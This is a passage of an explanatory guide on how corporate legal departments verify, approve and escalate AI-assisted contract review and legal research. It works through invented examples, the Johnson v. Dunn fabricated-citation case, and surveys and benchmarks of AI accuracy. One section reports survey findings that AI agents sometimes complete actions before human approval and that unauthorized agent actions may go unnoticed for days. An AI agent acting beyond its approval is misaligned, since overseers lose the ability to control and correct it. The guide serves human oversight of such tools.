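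For the oven manufacturer, the tool reports that the cap is worth about $33,000, below the minimum of about $67,000. It also reports that the cap covers data breaches, which is a second red point. The right to "improve the services" is harder to rate because the playbook has no position on it. Anthropic instructs the tool to treat such wording as possible permission to train AI on the customer's data, and to ask for the company's position if the playbook lacks one.

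The vendor's terms also link to a data processing agreement, which sets out how the vendor handles personal data, and make it part of the contract. The tool hasn't opened the link. Anthropic requires it to report the agreement as unread rather than missing, because a reader who thought it was missing might ask the vendor for a document that already binds the company.

Anthropic's instructions are inconsistent about deal-breakers. In one place, the tool is supposed to stop its detailed review when it finds one, but the report template continues the review "for completeness". Stopping saves little time when software does the reading, and it could delay the deal. If AI training were the manufacturer's deal-breaker and the tool stopped there, the lawyer might persuade the vendor to drop the data clause before anyone noticed the cap.

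### The lawyer's verification and edits

The commercial lawyer reads the vendor's full terms and asks for the order form, which the manager had not attached. The form requires one payment of about $133,000 each November, so the tool's $33,000 figure is wrong. If a data breach led to a claim in June, the manufacturer would have paid no fees in the previous three months, and the vendor could argue that its liability is zero.

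The tool read the clause correctly but assumed that the manufacturer paid in equal monthly amounts. Anthropic warns that different definitions of a "12-month cap" can produce amounts that differ tenfold, and tells the tool to quote the definition exactly. But a reader can't spot the problem from the quotation without also knowing the payment schedule.

The lawyer then finds a more serious problem. The manufacturer's contract with a hotel chain, one of its largest customers, forbids it from letting suppliers use the chain's information for their own purposes. The manufacturer would break that contract if the vendor used the chain's repair calls to improve its software. The tool did not have the hotel contract. Anthropic suggests searching for earlier agreements with the same vendor, but that search would not find an agreement with a customer.

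The lawyer also corrects the answer on the intake form, reads the data processing agreement and brings in a privacy colleague. The tool had treated the data clause as one the company needed a position on. The lawyer decides that the company cannot accept the clause as written.

Her edits to the contract are small. Changing "three" to "twelve" raises the cap to about $133,000 and keeps it from falling to zero, since the manufacturer makes one annual payment in every twelve-month period. Anthropic recommends small edits like this over replacing a whole clause, because the other party can read and accept them faster.

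Deleting "and improve" from the data clause isn't enough, because the vendor's definitions put call logs in a separate category called "usage data", which the restriction on customer data wouldn't cover. Anthropic warns about such definitions, and about contracts that incorporate a privacy policy the vendor can change on its own. The lawyer extends the restriction to the logs and adds a ban on training AI with any of the manufacturer's data.

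The vendor accepts the data changes and the twelve-month cap. In return, it asks for 60 days' notice instead of 30 if the manufacturer decides not to renew. It refuses unlimited liability for data breaches, confidentiality breaches and intellectual property claims, but offers a separate cap of $400,000 for them. This cap is three times the annual fees, which is within the playbook's acceptable range, so the lawyer can agree without asking the general counsel.

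Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry* (2026) reports that the company's own redlining (marking up contracts) now takes minutes per agreement instead of hours, but it doesn't report how many errors the company's lawyers found or missed. The guide also suggests measuring a trial of the software by how often lawyers keep the AI's draft without rewriting it. That rate would rise if the drafts improved, but also if the lawyers stopped reading them carefully.

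### Legal approval, business approval and signature

The vendor sends back a fourth version. The lawyer compares it with the third to confirm that nothing else has changed, because a late edit may not appear in the marked changes. She then approves version 4 in writing as legally fit, and warns that a serious data breach could cost more than $400,000. If the vendor later changes a clause, her approval doesn't cover the new version.

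Paragon Legal, a legal services company that advises corporate legal departments, surveyed more than 250 legal professionals. According to the ABA Journal's *Nearly half of in-house legal professionals report internal conflict because of AI*, 45% considered final contract approval an unacceptable use of AI, and 42% said the same of ethics and compliance judgments.

The other 55% wouldn't necessarily let AI approve a contract. Some may not have considered it, and Paragon also concludes that nearly all teams rely on attorneys to validate and finalize AI output. Paragon has a commercial interest in demand for human legal work, so its interpretation of the results deserves some caution.

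About a quarter of the survey's respondents had fully automated the flagging of risks, although two-thirds had needed to override or correct legal information from AI. A department can therefore reserve approval for a lawyer and still let software determine which clauses she reviews closely. The ABA Journal's *How much do legal leaders trust artificial intelligence in high-stakes decisions?* reports on a separate Paragon survey of 500 legal and business leaders, in which 36% had used AI-generated insights they did not fully trust.

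Business approval comes next in the example. The director of customer service decides whether the software is worth its price and the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Commercial Counsel Plugin* can turn a legal review into a two-paragraph summary for managers, but a summary that short might describe the contract as "within playbook" and leave out the lawyer's warning about a breach. The lawyer should check the summary too, because the director will probably read nothing else. He approves the purchase, including the $400,000 limit and the longer notice period.

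A vice-president with authority to sign contracts up to $500,000 then signs version 4. If someone attaches the vendor's original terms to the signature request by mistake, the earlier work is wasted. A similar problem could arise when employees first log in to the vendor's software and click "accept" on standard online terms written to replace any earlier agreement. The lawyer can guard against this by stating in the contract that it takes priority over online terms.

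Anthropic forbids its tool to send a contract for signature without explicit instruction, and the lawyer decides when a contract is ready to sign. If the user isn't a lawyer, the tool asks whether she has reviewed the contract with an attorney and waits for a clear "yes". It asks the same question before sending edits to the other party. If she answers "no", the tool gives her a one-page brief to take to a lawyer. The tool relies on the user's answer, so a company that wants proof of legal review needs the lawyer to record the approval.

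### Filing the signed contract

Staff store the signed contract with its approvals and enter its dates in a register. For subscriptions, Anthropic lists the fields to record, including the end of the first term, the notice period, the last day to cancel, the renewal price and the employee responsible. If the contract doesn't supply a field, the tool leaves it blank and flags it for a person to fill in.

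The oven manufacturer's subscription runs from November 1, 2026 to October 31, 2029. It requires 60 days' notice, so the last day to cancel is September 1, 2029. If the register still used the 30-day notice period from the vendor's first draft, it would show October 1. The company could then miss the real deadline and have to pay for another term, so staff need to take the dates from the signed version.

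OpenAI built an AI agent to help review signed contracts. According to Artificial Lawyer's *OpenAI Shows Off Contract Review Agent* (2025), the company's finance team went from reviewing hundreds of contracts a month to more than a thousand in less than six months, with only one new hire. Employees had been reading the contracts line by line and typing the details into a spreadsheet. The agent takes in PDFs, scans and phone photographs, and OpenAI says experts remain in control. This "contract review", as OpenAI calls it, can't serve as legal approval because the company has already signed the contracts.

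Filed contracts can also show where a playbook is out of date. The Anthropic plugin proposes a change when lawyers have overridden the playbook on the same clause at least five times in twelve months. If the oven manufacturer keeps accepting six-month caps, its twelve-month position may be unrealistic. But if it accepted them in a hurry from small vendors, a lower standard would make future contracts worse. A lawyer should look at the reasons for the exceptions before accepting the proposal.

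### From a legal question to an approved answer

Suppose the oven manufacturer's sales director asks, "May we terminate this distributor?" The distributor resells the manufacturer's ovens to restaurants in Wisconsin. The director attaches the contract and says the distributor has missed its sales targets for two years.

The AI tool's answer is yes. The contract lets either party end it on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, and Delaware law governs it. The tool cites two Delaware cases in which courts enforced similar clauses. Its description of the contract is accurate.

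The lawyer first checks the two cases. The Alabama State Bar advises lawyers to check every AI citation in an authoritative database such as Westlaw or Lexis before a court filing, and the same check makes sense for an internal memo. Anthropic has its tool label each citation by origin, such as a research database, a web search or the model's memory. Citations from the web and from memory are marked "verify", and the lawyer should open those first, but she still has to read the cases that came from a database.

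Anthropic's instructions contain an example of a citation that needs checking. They place California's automatic-renewal law in the "GBL", the usual abbreviation for New York's General Business Law. The section numbers are right, but the law is in California's Business and Professions Code. Anthropic labeled that line "verify", and a lawyer who looked up the law would quickly find the mistake.

Both Delaware cases are real and relevant, but the answer is still unsafe to rely on because the distributor is in Wisconsin. The Wisconsin Fair Dealership Law forbids a supplier from ending a dealership without good cause, and a contract cannot remove that protection. The supplier must ordinarily give 90 days' written notice with its reasons and allow the dealer 60 days to correct the problem. The law also covers substantial changes to a dealer's competitive position, so the manufacturer might not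 avoid the law by keeping the contract and selling directly to the same restaurants.

The director's question did not mention Wisconsin, and the tool relied on the contract's choice of Delaware. The Alabama State Bar recommends that lawyers specify the jurisdiction in the prompt and ask the AI to identify its sources. Doing so would have improved the search, but the lawyer would still have to decide which jurisdictions matter. A search with few results doesn't prove that no law applies. Anthropic instructs its tool to report when it finds little and then stop, so that a lawyer can decide whether to accept weaker sources.

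The lawyer also checks the facts by asking for the sales records, and finds that the parties lowered the targets in an amendment last year. The distributor has since met the new targets. The director had attached only the original contract, so the tool could not have found the change. If the company needs good cause, the missed targets now look like a weak reason.

The tool's answer also assumed, without stating it, that the original contract was still complete and that no special law protected the distributor. Whether the Wisconsin law applies depends partly on whether the two businesses have a "community of interest", which courts judge from facts such as their shared investment and dependence on each other. So the lawyer asks how much of its income the distributor gets from the ovens and how much it has spent on spare parts and training.

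She replies that the company should not send a termination notice on the present facts. The Wisconsin law probably applies, and the company probably lacks good cause. The director could continue the relationship, document any new failures or offer the distributor money to leave. She lists the facts her answer depends on and limits it to this distributor, so that nobody later applies it to a distributor in Ohio.

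This check differs from contract review mainly in what the lawyer has to look for outside the document. A playbook lists the terms a contract should contain, so the lawyer can find a missing term by comparing the two. If a legal memo omits the Wisconsin law, nothing in the memo shows the omission, and opening every cited case would not reveal it. The lawyer finds it only if she knows or suspects that such laws exist.

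The lawyer also has less power to fix the problem. In the software purchase, she could reduce an uncertain risk by changing the wording before anyone signed. The distributor's contract already binds the company, and she can't change Wisconsin law. A termination letter may break the contract or the law, and if the company then changes its mind, the distributor may not agree to drop the dispute.

Contract review still requires some legal research. Anthropic has the tool check whether the playbook's positions are enforceable under the law that governs the contract. California, for example, refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements, so a noncompete clause could match the playbook and still be unenforceable there.

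### The approval record

After either kind of work, the department should record what the AI produced and why the lawyer approved or rejected it. To the log that the Alabama State Bar recommends, a legal department should add the approver and her reasons, because a list of checks doesn't show who made the decision. The two invented matters could have these records:

| Entry | Software subscription | Distributor question |
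|---|---|---|
| Tool | AI tool and playbook, with version numbers | AI tool and legal research database, with version numbers where available |
| Date | First pass on October 5, 2026; legal approval on October 19 | Draft answer on October 6, 2026; final answer on October 9 |
| Task | Compare the vendor's terms with the buyer's playbook | Determine whether the company may terminate a Wisconsin distributor |
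| Output | First-pass report and proposed edits | Draft memo answering "yes" |
| Checks made | Read the full terms, order form and data processing agreement; checked the hotel chain's contract; compared versions 3 and 4 | Read both cited cases; researched Wisconsin law; read the contract, its amendment and the sales records |
| Approver | Commercial lawyer, by name | Commercial lawyer, by name |
| Reasons | The data clause now fits the hotel contract, and the caps are within the playbook; warned that a breach could cost more than $400,000 | Replaced the AI's "yes" because Wisconsin law probably requires good cause and the distributor met its amended targets |

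The first-pass report can't substitute for this record. Anthropic's template has a line for the person whose approval the company needs, but a name there doesn't prove that the person gave it. The record should also link to the exact version of the contract or answer that the lawyer approved.

A few lines are enough for most matters. The lawyer should write them when she approves the work, while she still remembers what she checked. She should keep them factual, because opponents in a lawsuit may be able to demand them.

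## Who makes the decision, and when does it move up the chain?

An approval record shows who approved a contract, but the company must decide in advance who has the authority to approve it. A rule that only requires "legal" to approve is too vague, because several lawyers may work on one contract and each may assume a colleague has dealt with the difficult clause.

Suppose the oven manufacturer had such a procedure when it bought the call software. The privacy lawyer reads the data processing agreement and writes "fine from my side". The commercial lawyer assumes this covers the vendor's right to use customer data to improve its services, which the privacy lawyer never considered. The customer service manager then tells her director that legal has approved the contract, although no lawyer has decided whether the company can accept that right.

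AI adds to the confusion about who approved a contract. In the International Bar Association article *The modernisation of the in-house legal function*, Thomas (2026) describes how lawyers may feel they only followed the system, while the business thinks the lawyers approved the contract because the tool cleared it. Stacey Quaye, who heads product legal work at the financial technology company Tipalti, adds that the system may record an approval while the reasoning stays in a chat thread.

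A named lawyer, rather than the department, should be responsible for the decision because a department doesn't hold a licence to practise law. A lawyer who knows that the decision is hers also has less reason to assume that someone else has checked the work.

### A sample decision table

The table below shows how the oven manufacturer might divide its decisions. The amounts are invented, and "exposure" means the most the company could realistically lose under the contract.

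| Who decides | What this person decides | When the matter moves on | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract manager | Whether a contract of up to $250,000 fits limits that a lawyer approved in advance | To counsel, if any clause falls outside those limits | A second contract manager |
| Counsel | Legal approval of contracts within the playbook | To specialist counsel for listed subjects; to the general counsel for a red clause | Another commercial lawyer |
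| Specialist counsel | Whether a term is lawful in her field, such as privacy or employment | To the general counsel, if the law is unsettled or counsel disagrees | An outside lawyer in the same field |
| General counsel | Exceptions for red clauses; whether a doubtful legal position is defensible | To the chief executive, if exposure exceeds $1 million or a manager persists in illegal conduct | Deputy general counsel |
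| Chief executive | Whether to accept a lawful exposure of $1 million to $10 million | To the board, if exposure exceeds $10 million or the chief executive won't stop illegal conduct | Chief financial officer |
| Board | Whether to accept a larger lawful exposure; how to stop illegal conduct that management has allowed | No higher body inside the company | A board committee with written authority |

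Business unit directors can give business approval for exposures up to $1 million. Above that amount, the chief executive or the board must give it. The general counsel makes the final decision on legal questions and can ask an outside lawyer if she is unsure.

The company's own version should give names as well as titles, and someone has to update it when people leave. It also has to provide deputies for when people are on holiday. A deputy needs the same qualifications as the person she replaces, so the chief financial officer can stand in for the chief executive on a business risk but not for the general counsel on a point of law. The deputy also shouldn't be the person who asked for the contract.

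The company should state when a deputy takes over, for example after one working day without a reply. A missing reply must never count as approval. If the workflow software sends a contract for signature because the general counsel hasn't answered within 48 hours, the contract goes out without her approval.

### Four kinds of escalation trigger

An escalation trigger is a stated condition for sending a matter to a more senior or more specialised decision maker. Most triggers concern the matter's value, a particular clause, the subject involved or uncertainty.

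**Value** is the easiest trigger to automate, but employees can easily avoid it. A manager who wants to keep a $400,000 purchase below the $250,000 limit can split it into two $200,000 orders. The company can prevent this by applying the limit to the total it has agreed to buy from the same vendor over twelve months. It should also set a separate limit on exposure.

Clause triggers cover terms that the company wants a particular person to see, such as unlimited liability or a promise not to sell to someone's competitors. The company should describe these terms by their effect. If the trigger is the heading "Exclusivity", the tool may miss a sentence in the pricing schedule that has much the same effect, such as one that makes the manufacturer refund every discount if it supplies a rival restaurant chain.

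**Subject** triggers usually send a matter to a specialist rather than to someone more senior, because the general counsel may know less about privacy than the privacy lawyer does. To catch contracts that could affect litigation, the intake system should compare the other party's name with a list of current disputes. Suppose the manufacturer is suing a supplier over faulty thermostats while its purchasing team negotiates a new order with the same supplier. The draft order includes a mutual release of "all existing claims". A commercial lawyer who doesn't know about the lawsuit might accept the release as standard wording and give up the claim.

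**Uncertainty** is the hardest condition to define. It arises, for example, when the playbook has no position on a clause, as happened with the call software vendor's right to improve its services. The lawyer can decide for that contract, but someone also has to set the company's position for the next one. Otherwise, different lawyers may give the same vendor different answers.

The AI and the lawyer may also disagree. If the tool clears a clause and the lawyer finds a problem, she can correct it without asking anyone, but she should tell the person who maintains the tool, since other contracts may contain the same error. If the tool flags a serious problem and she thinks the flag is wrong, a second lawyer could review the clause before she dismisses the warning.

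Escalating every disagreement between a lawyer and the tool would be a mistake, because a busy lawyer could then avoid delay by agreeing with the tool. This would strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Disagreement also fails as a trigger when the lawyer and the tool make the same error. If the lawyer in the distributor example had also overlooked Wisconsin law, she would have agreed with the tool's "yes", and the question would not have been escalated.

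### What happens when a trigger is badly set

Suppose the manufacturer signs 2,000 contracts a year and sends the general counsel every contract with a yellow or red clause. If 30% have one, she receives 600 contracts. At 20 minutes each, they take 200 hours, or five working weeks. If only 5% have a red clause and she sees only those, she receives 100 contracts, which take about 33 hours.

Senior people do seem to approve contracts in large numbers. A separate survey by Icertis, which sells contract management software, covered executives at companies with more than 5,000 employees in the United States, Britain and India. Over half said they review and approve more than 500 contracts a year, and nearly 20% said more than 1,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than two contracts a day for the first group and more than four for the second. The figures don't show how carefully the executives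 read them, but a chief executive with four contracts a day on top of other work is unlikely to study each one.

If the trigger is set too high, risky contracts can miss specialist review. If the manufacturer escalated only contracts above $250,000, a $40,000 contract that gave a marketing agency every customer's name and address would never reach a privacy lawyer. The company might not notice, because nobody would complain about a contract that wasn't escalated.

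Quaye warns that if the risk levels are wrong, "you've just industrialised the wrong answer". A company should therefore check each trigger against both the contracts that escalated and those that didn't. If the general counsel approved 98 of the last 100 escalated contracts without changes, either the trigger is too low or she isn't reading them. A lawyer should also read a random sample of the contracts that didn't escalate. If she finds serious problems, the trigger is missing a condition.

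### Who answers for an AI agent's mistake?

Escalation triggers work only if someone can stop a matter and pass it on, and an AI agent may act before anyone has the chance. The most detailed recent survey on this comes from Icertis, which sells such software. Its *2026 Legal Outlook* (May 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 corporate legal professionals. The press release, *Half of Legal Teams Are Poised to Close the Agentic AI Visibility Gap*, gives the sample as more than 1,000, all in the United States. Icertis publishes no response rate or margin of error.

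One question was who would be responsible if an agent made a mistake while working for a department other than legal. The answers divided almost evenly:

| Who would be responsible | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The team that deployed the agent | 23% |
| The team that manages it from day to day | 23% |
| It depends on the scenario | 22% |
| The legal department | 10% |

These answers add up to 78%, and Icertis doesn't account for the rest. The split could arise even if every company had a clear rule, because some might blame the deployer and others the manager. Icertis attributes the variation to different tools, policies and attitudes to risk. "It depends" can be a good answer if the company has written down the deciding factors.

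The findings on oversight are more worrying. While 39% of respondents were very confident that they could see their AI agents' actions in real time, another 39% expected to catch an unauthorized action only after it had happened, and 8% said one could go unnoticed for days or weeks. For legal errors in AI output, 40% said they review everything in detail and would catch a substantive error quickly, while 38% were only somewhat confident and expected to catch errors afterwards. Only 26% were very confident that their AI was accurate enough for high-stakes decisions, and 49% said they must apply human judgment before trusting it.

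Most respondents did not let AI agents work on contracts unsupervised. According to the press release, 46% mainly used AI as an assistant that doesn't act by itself, and 23% said it occasionally handled tasks autonomously with humans involved. Nearly 10% said human review was already the exception. However, more than 40% said their organization's most advanced AI tools complete actions before a person reviews and approves them. This practice would not follow the Alabama State Bar's advice to have a human checkpoint before an agent acts.

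Only 23% had a comprehensive written policy for agentic AI, and 34% said their general AI policy covered it well enough. The full survey report says that nearly 60% expect to be ready to govern AI agents over the next 12 to 24 months, though the press release says they "are prepared" to do so.

More than 70% of respondents said their teams used general-purpose AI models in legal work, 65% said they used them on contracts, and 23% said their AI data stayed entirely within legal systems. Icertis argues that contract data should guide AI agents throughout a company, though only 38% of respondents saw contracts as a way to govern AI. LawNext points out that Icertis's own product is positioned to solve the problem the company describes.

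In the same survey, 35% called the legal department the primary owner of the company's AI use policies. Lexology's *Who owns AI risk when nobody fully owns AI governance?* (2026) reports that 20% of the more than 120 in-house professionals surveyed called legal the primary owner of AI governance, and only 14% had fully implemented a governance framework. The questions differ, but neither result suggests that a company can safely assume its legal department is responsible for AI.

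A company can settle much of the question of responsibility by naming the people who answer for each agent. Suppose the purchasing team's agent is supposed to accept only liability caps of at least six months' fees, but it accepts a three-month cap. Counsel answers for this if she wrote "three" in the approved limits by mistake, and a purchasing manager does if he changed the setting to speed up a deal. The company needs a log of changes to the settings to tell which happened.

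### When a business leader overrules counsel

The professional rules already supply part of a chain of command. Suppose the manufacturer's sales director is negotiating with a Texas company that will distribute its ovens. The lawyer objects to two terms, one of which requires the manufacturer to buy back unsold ovens at full price and could cost it $600,000. The director says the distributor won't sign without the buyback term, and he accepts the risk.

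He is entitled to do so because the term is lawful and the exposure is within his $1 million authority. The lawyer records her warning and approves the contract as legally fit.

The other term concerns territory. The Texas distributor also makes its own ovens. Under the draft, it won't sell those ovens in the Midwest, and the manufacturer won't sell to restaurants in Texas except through the distributor. The AI tool rates the clause yellow because the playbook allows exclusive territories for distributors. The lawyer notices that the two companies are competitors, and the antitrust specialist concludes that the promise about the Midwest doesn't help the distribution deal and only divides the market. In the United States, such an agreement between competitors is ordinarily illegal and can be a crime, so accepting it isn't a business decision, even if the director is willing to "take the risk."

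The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.13 covers this situation, and Nebraska has adopted the same text. Under the comments in Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.13. Organization as client*, the lawyer should consider how serious the violation is, who is responsible and what seems to motivate that person. She may first ask the director to reconsider or suggest another legal opinion. If he had misunderstood the law and now deletes the promise, she may reasonably take the matter no further. If he persists, she must refer it upward, starting here with the general counsel. If he plans to sign that afternoon, she may have to refer it upward before speaking to him. Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Representing Organizations and Reporting Client Problems* lists similar steps under the Texas rule.

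The duty applies only when the lawyer "knows" of the conduct, but the Nebraska comment adds that knowledge can be inferred from circumstances and that a lawyer "cannot ignore the obvious". An AI warning isn't knowledge, because the tool may be wrong. But a lawyer who closed a warning about dividing markets without reading the clause would find it hard to deny knowing about the conduct later.

If the board insists on a clear violation, or fails to deal with it in time, the Model Rule lets the lawyer reveal confidential information outside the company, provided she reasonably believes the violation is reasonably certain to cause the company substantial injury. She may reveal only what is necessary to prevent that injury. States differ on this permission, and the D.C. Bar notes that its own rule doesn't include it. A lawyer who reasonably believes the company dismissed her for taking these steps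 must do what she reasonably believes necessary to make sure the board learns of her dismissal.

Many disputes fall between a bad bargain and a clearly illegal act. In the Wisconsin example, the lawyer thought the manufacturer probably lacked good cause to terminate its distributor, but a court might disagree. If the sales director wants to go ahead, the company can take a defensible legal position and accept the cost of losing. The table has the general counsel decide whether the position is defensible, because that is a legal question. If she finds that it is, the director decides whether to take the chance. This division keeps the director from treating an illegal act as a mere risk and a cautious lawyer from treating every legal risk as illegal.

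### When a junior lawyer disagrees with her supervisor

Within the legal department, Rule 5.2 governs what a junior lawyer may leave to her supervisor. Under North Dakota Courts' *Rule 5.2 Responsibilities of a Subordinate Lawyer* (2006), a lawyer is bound by the professional rules even when she acts on someone else's instructions. However, she doesn't violate them if she follows a supervisor's "reasonable resolution of an arguable question of professional duty".

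Suppose a junior lawyer worries that uploading a customer's draft to the company's AI workspace would breach her duty of confidentiality. Her supervisor studies the access settings and the vendor's terms and decides that the upload is allowed. If the question was arguable and his answer was reasonable, the junior lawyer is protected even if a disciplinary body later disagrees.

Suppose a supervisor tells a junior lawyer to record that she has verified a contract when she has only read the AI's summary. Whether she may do so has only one reasonable answer, so both lawyers are responsible. The comment adds that a supervisor's instruction can still be relevant to whether the junior lawyer knew enough to commit a violation.

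The protection for junior lawyers who follow a supervisor's decision concerns professional duties. It doesn't make the supervisor's reading of a liability cap correct. It may also rarely apply. *The Silliest Rule of Professional Conduct*, an essay in The Professional Lawyer, argues that the rule applies in so few cases that it is hard to invent one. A department therefore shouldn't tell its junior lawyers that a supervisor's approval protects them. It would do better to let them take a disagreement to another senior lawyer, since the supervisor who made the decision may not be the best person to reconsider it.

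### Additional rules for listed companies

Lawyers for companies that sell securities to the public in the United States may have a further duty to report under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003), known as Part 205. The rules cover a lawyer who advises the company on securities law for a document she has notice will be filed with the SEC, even if she never appears at a hearing. A lawyer who only negotiates office leases may fall outside the rules.

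Suppose the oven manufacturer is publicly traded, and an AI tool that sorts signed contracts finds a side letter that lets a distributor return any unsold ovens, although the company has recorded them as final sales. A lawyer advising on the quarterly report sees the letter and realizes that the reported revenue may be false.

She doesn't have to be certain before she reports. Part 205 applies to credible evidence that would make it unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that a material violation is reasonably likely. This is a lower threshold than the knowledge that Rule 1.13 requires, and the steps are more specific:

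1. The lawyer reports the evidence at once to the chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the chief executive. If she works under another supervising lawyer, she can meet her duty by reporting to that lawyer, who must then take it further.
2. The chief legal officer makes an appropriate inquiry. Unless she reasonably believes that there is no violation, she must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond properly. Either way, she tells the reporting lawyer the result.
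3. If the reporting lawyer doesn't reasonably believe that the company has responded appropriately within a reasonable time, she reports to the audit committee of the board. If the company has no such committee, she goes to another committee of independent directors or the full board.

A lawyer may skip the first step if she reasonably believes that reporting to both officers would be futile. Some companies have a special compliance committee of independent directors. A lawyer who reports to that committee has met her duty and doesn't have to judge the company's response.

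The SEC can censure lawyers who break these rules or bar them from practising before it. Part 205 also lets a lawyer disclose confidential information to the SEC in limited cases, for example when she reasonably believes disclosure is necessary to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial financial injury.

The duty begins when a lawyer becomes aware of the evidence. If the AI tool had filed the side letter under "miscellaneous", or sent its alert to an inbox that nobody reads, no lawyer would have had a duty to report it. A listed company should therefore name a lawyer to receive such alerts and give her a deputy.

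### Johnson v. Dunn: a chain that existed on paper

A written chain of responsibility can fail even among experienced lawyers. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, a prisoner sued a former head of the state's prison system. In May 2025, the official's law firm, Butler Snow, filed two motions with five false citations generated by ChatGPT. The prisoner's lawyers noticed the errors.

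William Cranford, a lawyer at the firm, wrote the first drafts and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner and assistant leader of the practice group, added the citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Cranford checked the edits for grammar and typos, then signed and filed both motions. He said he didn't usually check citations that his supervisors had added.

William Lunsford, the partner who led the group, also had his name on both motions. He hadn't read the first. He skimmed the second and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes, partly because Reeves had already reviewed it. Neither he nor Cranford knew that Reeves had used ChatGPT.

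The firm had warned all its lawyers about AI in June 2023. Its policy required lawyers to get written permission from a practice group leader before using AI for research, and to check the results fully by traditional methods. Practice group leaders didn't need permission. Reeves admitted that he knew about the limits and hadn't followed them, and Lunsford said he had never received a request. Artigliere (2025), a retired judge, stresses in the commentary *When AI Policies Fail* that the firm had an AI committee and experienced litigators as well as written policies.

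The review process was designed to catch a junior lawyer's mistakes by having partners review drafts. But the false citations came from a partner, and the junior lawyer didn't think it was his job to check them. Lunsford thought the lawyer who added a citation was responsible for it. Each assumption might seem reasonable on its own, but together they meant that nobody opened the cases.

The court publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar and other licensing authorities. It also ordered them to give the decision to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in their other pending cases, and to every lawyer at their firm. Reeves's admission didn't excuse the others, because Cranford had signed without checking and Lunsford had neither checked nor asked anyone else to. Rule 5.2 would probably not have helped Cranford, since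 there is no arguable question about a lawyer's duty to make sure the cases he cites exist.

The court released two other lawyers, one who had only been copied on the emails and one whose name was on a motion by mistake. It also released the firm, Butler Snow, finding that the firm had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct and had responded seriously. Butler Snow had paid another law firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and that firm found no other fabrications.

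The court may have released the firm partly because of the type of motion. Federal Rule 11, which governs most court filings, ordinarily makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, but it doesn't apply to motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The court had to use its inherent power instead, which requires bad faith or something equivalent, and it judged the firm on its own conduct. A firm with the same policy might not be released if the motion were different. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025) reports that in another Alabama case, the judge reprimanded the lawyer while the firm avoided court sanctions.

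The court's powers don't carry over to contracts. A lawyer who files a motion answers to the judge for its accuracy, while a vice-president who signs a contract is usually binding the company, not vouching for a legal analysis. The other party to a contract also has less reason to expose a mistake than the prisoner's lawyers had. The court spared both the firm and its client, but a company can lose money on a contract its lawyers misread even if its AI policy is excellent.

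The same kind of review failure can happen in a legal department. A general counsel might use AI to rewrite an indemnity late in a negotiation and send it to a junior lawyer, who corrects only the punctuation before releasing it. In one of the Butler Snow motions, Reeves's additions appeared as ordinary text rather than marked changes, which can also happen in a contract. The company can reduce this risk by requiring a named lawyer to verify any text added after legal review, including the general counsel's own additions.

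## How much checking does AI work need, and do lawyers catch the errors?

A named approver can stop only the errors she finds, and the number of errors in AI work depends on the task. In recent tests, AI tools did better than lawyers at answering questions about a document but worse at marking up a contract. A department that checks all AI work equally will therefore spend too much time on some tasks and too little on others.

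### How often the tools make mistakes

RedlineBench is a 2026 contract negotiation test created by the data company micro1 and the AI law firm Crosby. Senior attorneys negotiated software contracts between a small vendor and much larger customers, in three scenarios of four rounds each. For every round, they wrote pass-or-fail criteria based on the edits they considered most important. Four AI models then took the attorneys' role, and three AI judges scored the models' edits against the criteria.

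The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 50.5%, and the others scored between 44% and 47%. The models were graded against the attorneys' own work, and a second group of attorneys would presumably miss some of the first group's criteria too, so these scores don't mean that half of the models' edits were wrong.

Models scored between 18% and 30% in the opening round, when they had to find the problems in an unmarked contract, and between 50% and 59% in later rounds, when the other side had already marked up the text. The attorneys agreed with one another most about the opening edits, so differences in taste don't explain the low scores in that round.

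The models also accepted too many of the other side's edits. They met 80% to 99% of the criteria that called for accepting an edit, but only 6% to 50% of those that called for rejecting one. A lawyer reviewing an AI markup should therefore check the accepted edits most carefully. She also has more text to check, because the models' own edits averaged 318 to 518 characters, compared with 101 for the attorneys' edits.

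A Japanese test produced similar results. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) gave models a clause from the other party and scored the risks they listed against checklists drawn from official commentary. A Claude Opus model covered 47.5% of the checklist points, and the open models covered 17% to 27%. One specialized open model covered only 24% in review but scored 83% when it had to write a contract from a list of agreed terms. These models seem much better at following stated instructions than at finding problems nobody has listed.

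The February 2025 study by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, covers the most tasks of any direct comparison between AI and lawyers. Law firms supplied more than 500 sample questions with model answers. Independent lawyers answered the questions without AI and without knowing they were in a study, and four commercial legal AI tools received the same instructions. An AI model scored each element of each answer.

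| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Marking up contracts | 79.7% | 65.0% |
| Research in U.S. company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% |
| Extracting information from documents | 71.1% | 75.1% |
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% |
| Summarizing documents | 50.3% | 77.2% |

The tools often failed by leaving something out. For one question, they had to find all the text that disclaimed warranties, which appeared in three clauses. Every tool found at least one clause, but none found all three. The results are more than a year and a half old, and they may overstate how well the tools perform because vendors chose their tasks and could withdraw before publication.

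LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a comparison of 13 AI tools with lawyers on 30 drafting tasks. The lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer reached 70% and the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%, a difference of one draft (21 against 22) if each wrote one per task. National Law Review adds that the leading tools were slightly behind the lawyers on usefulness.

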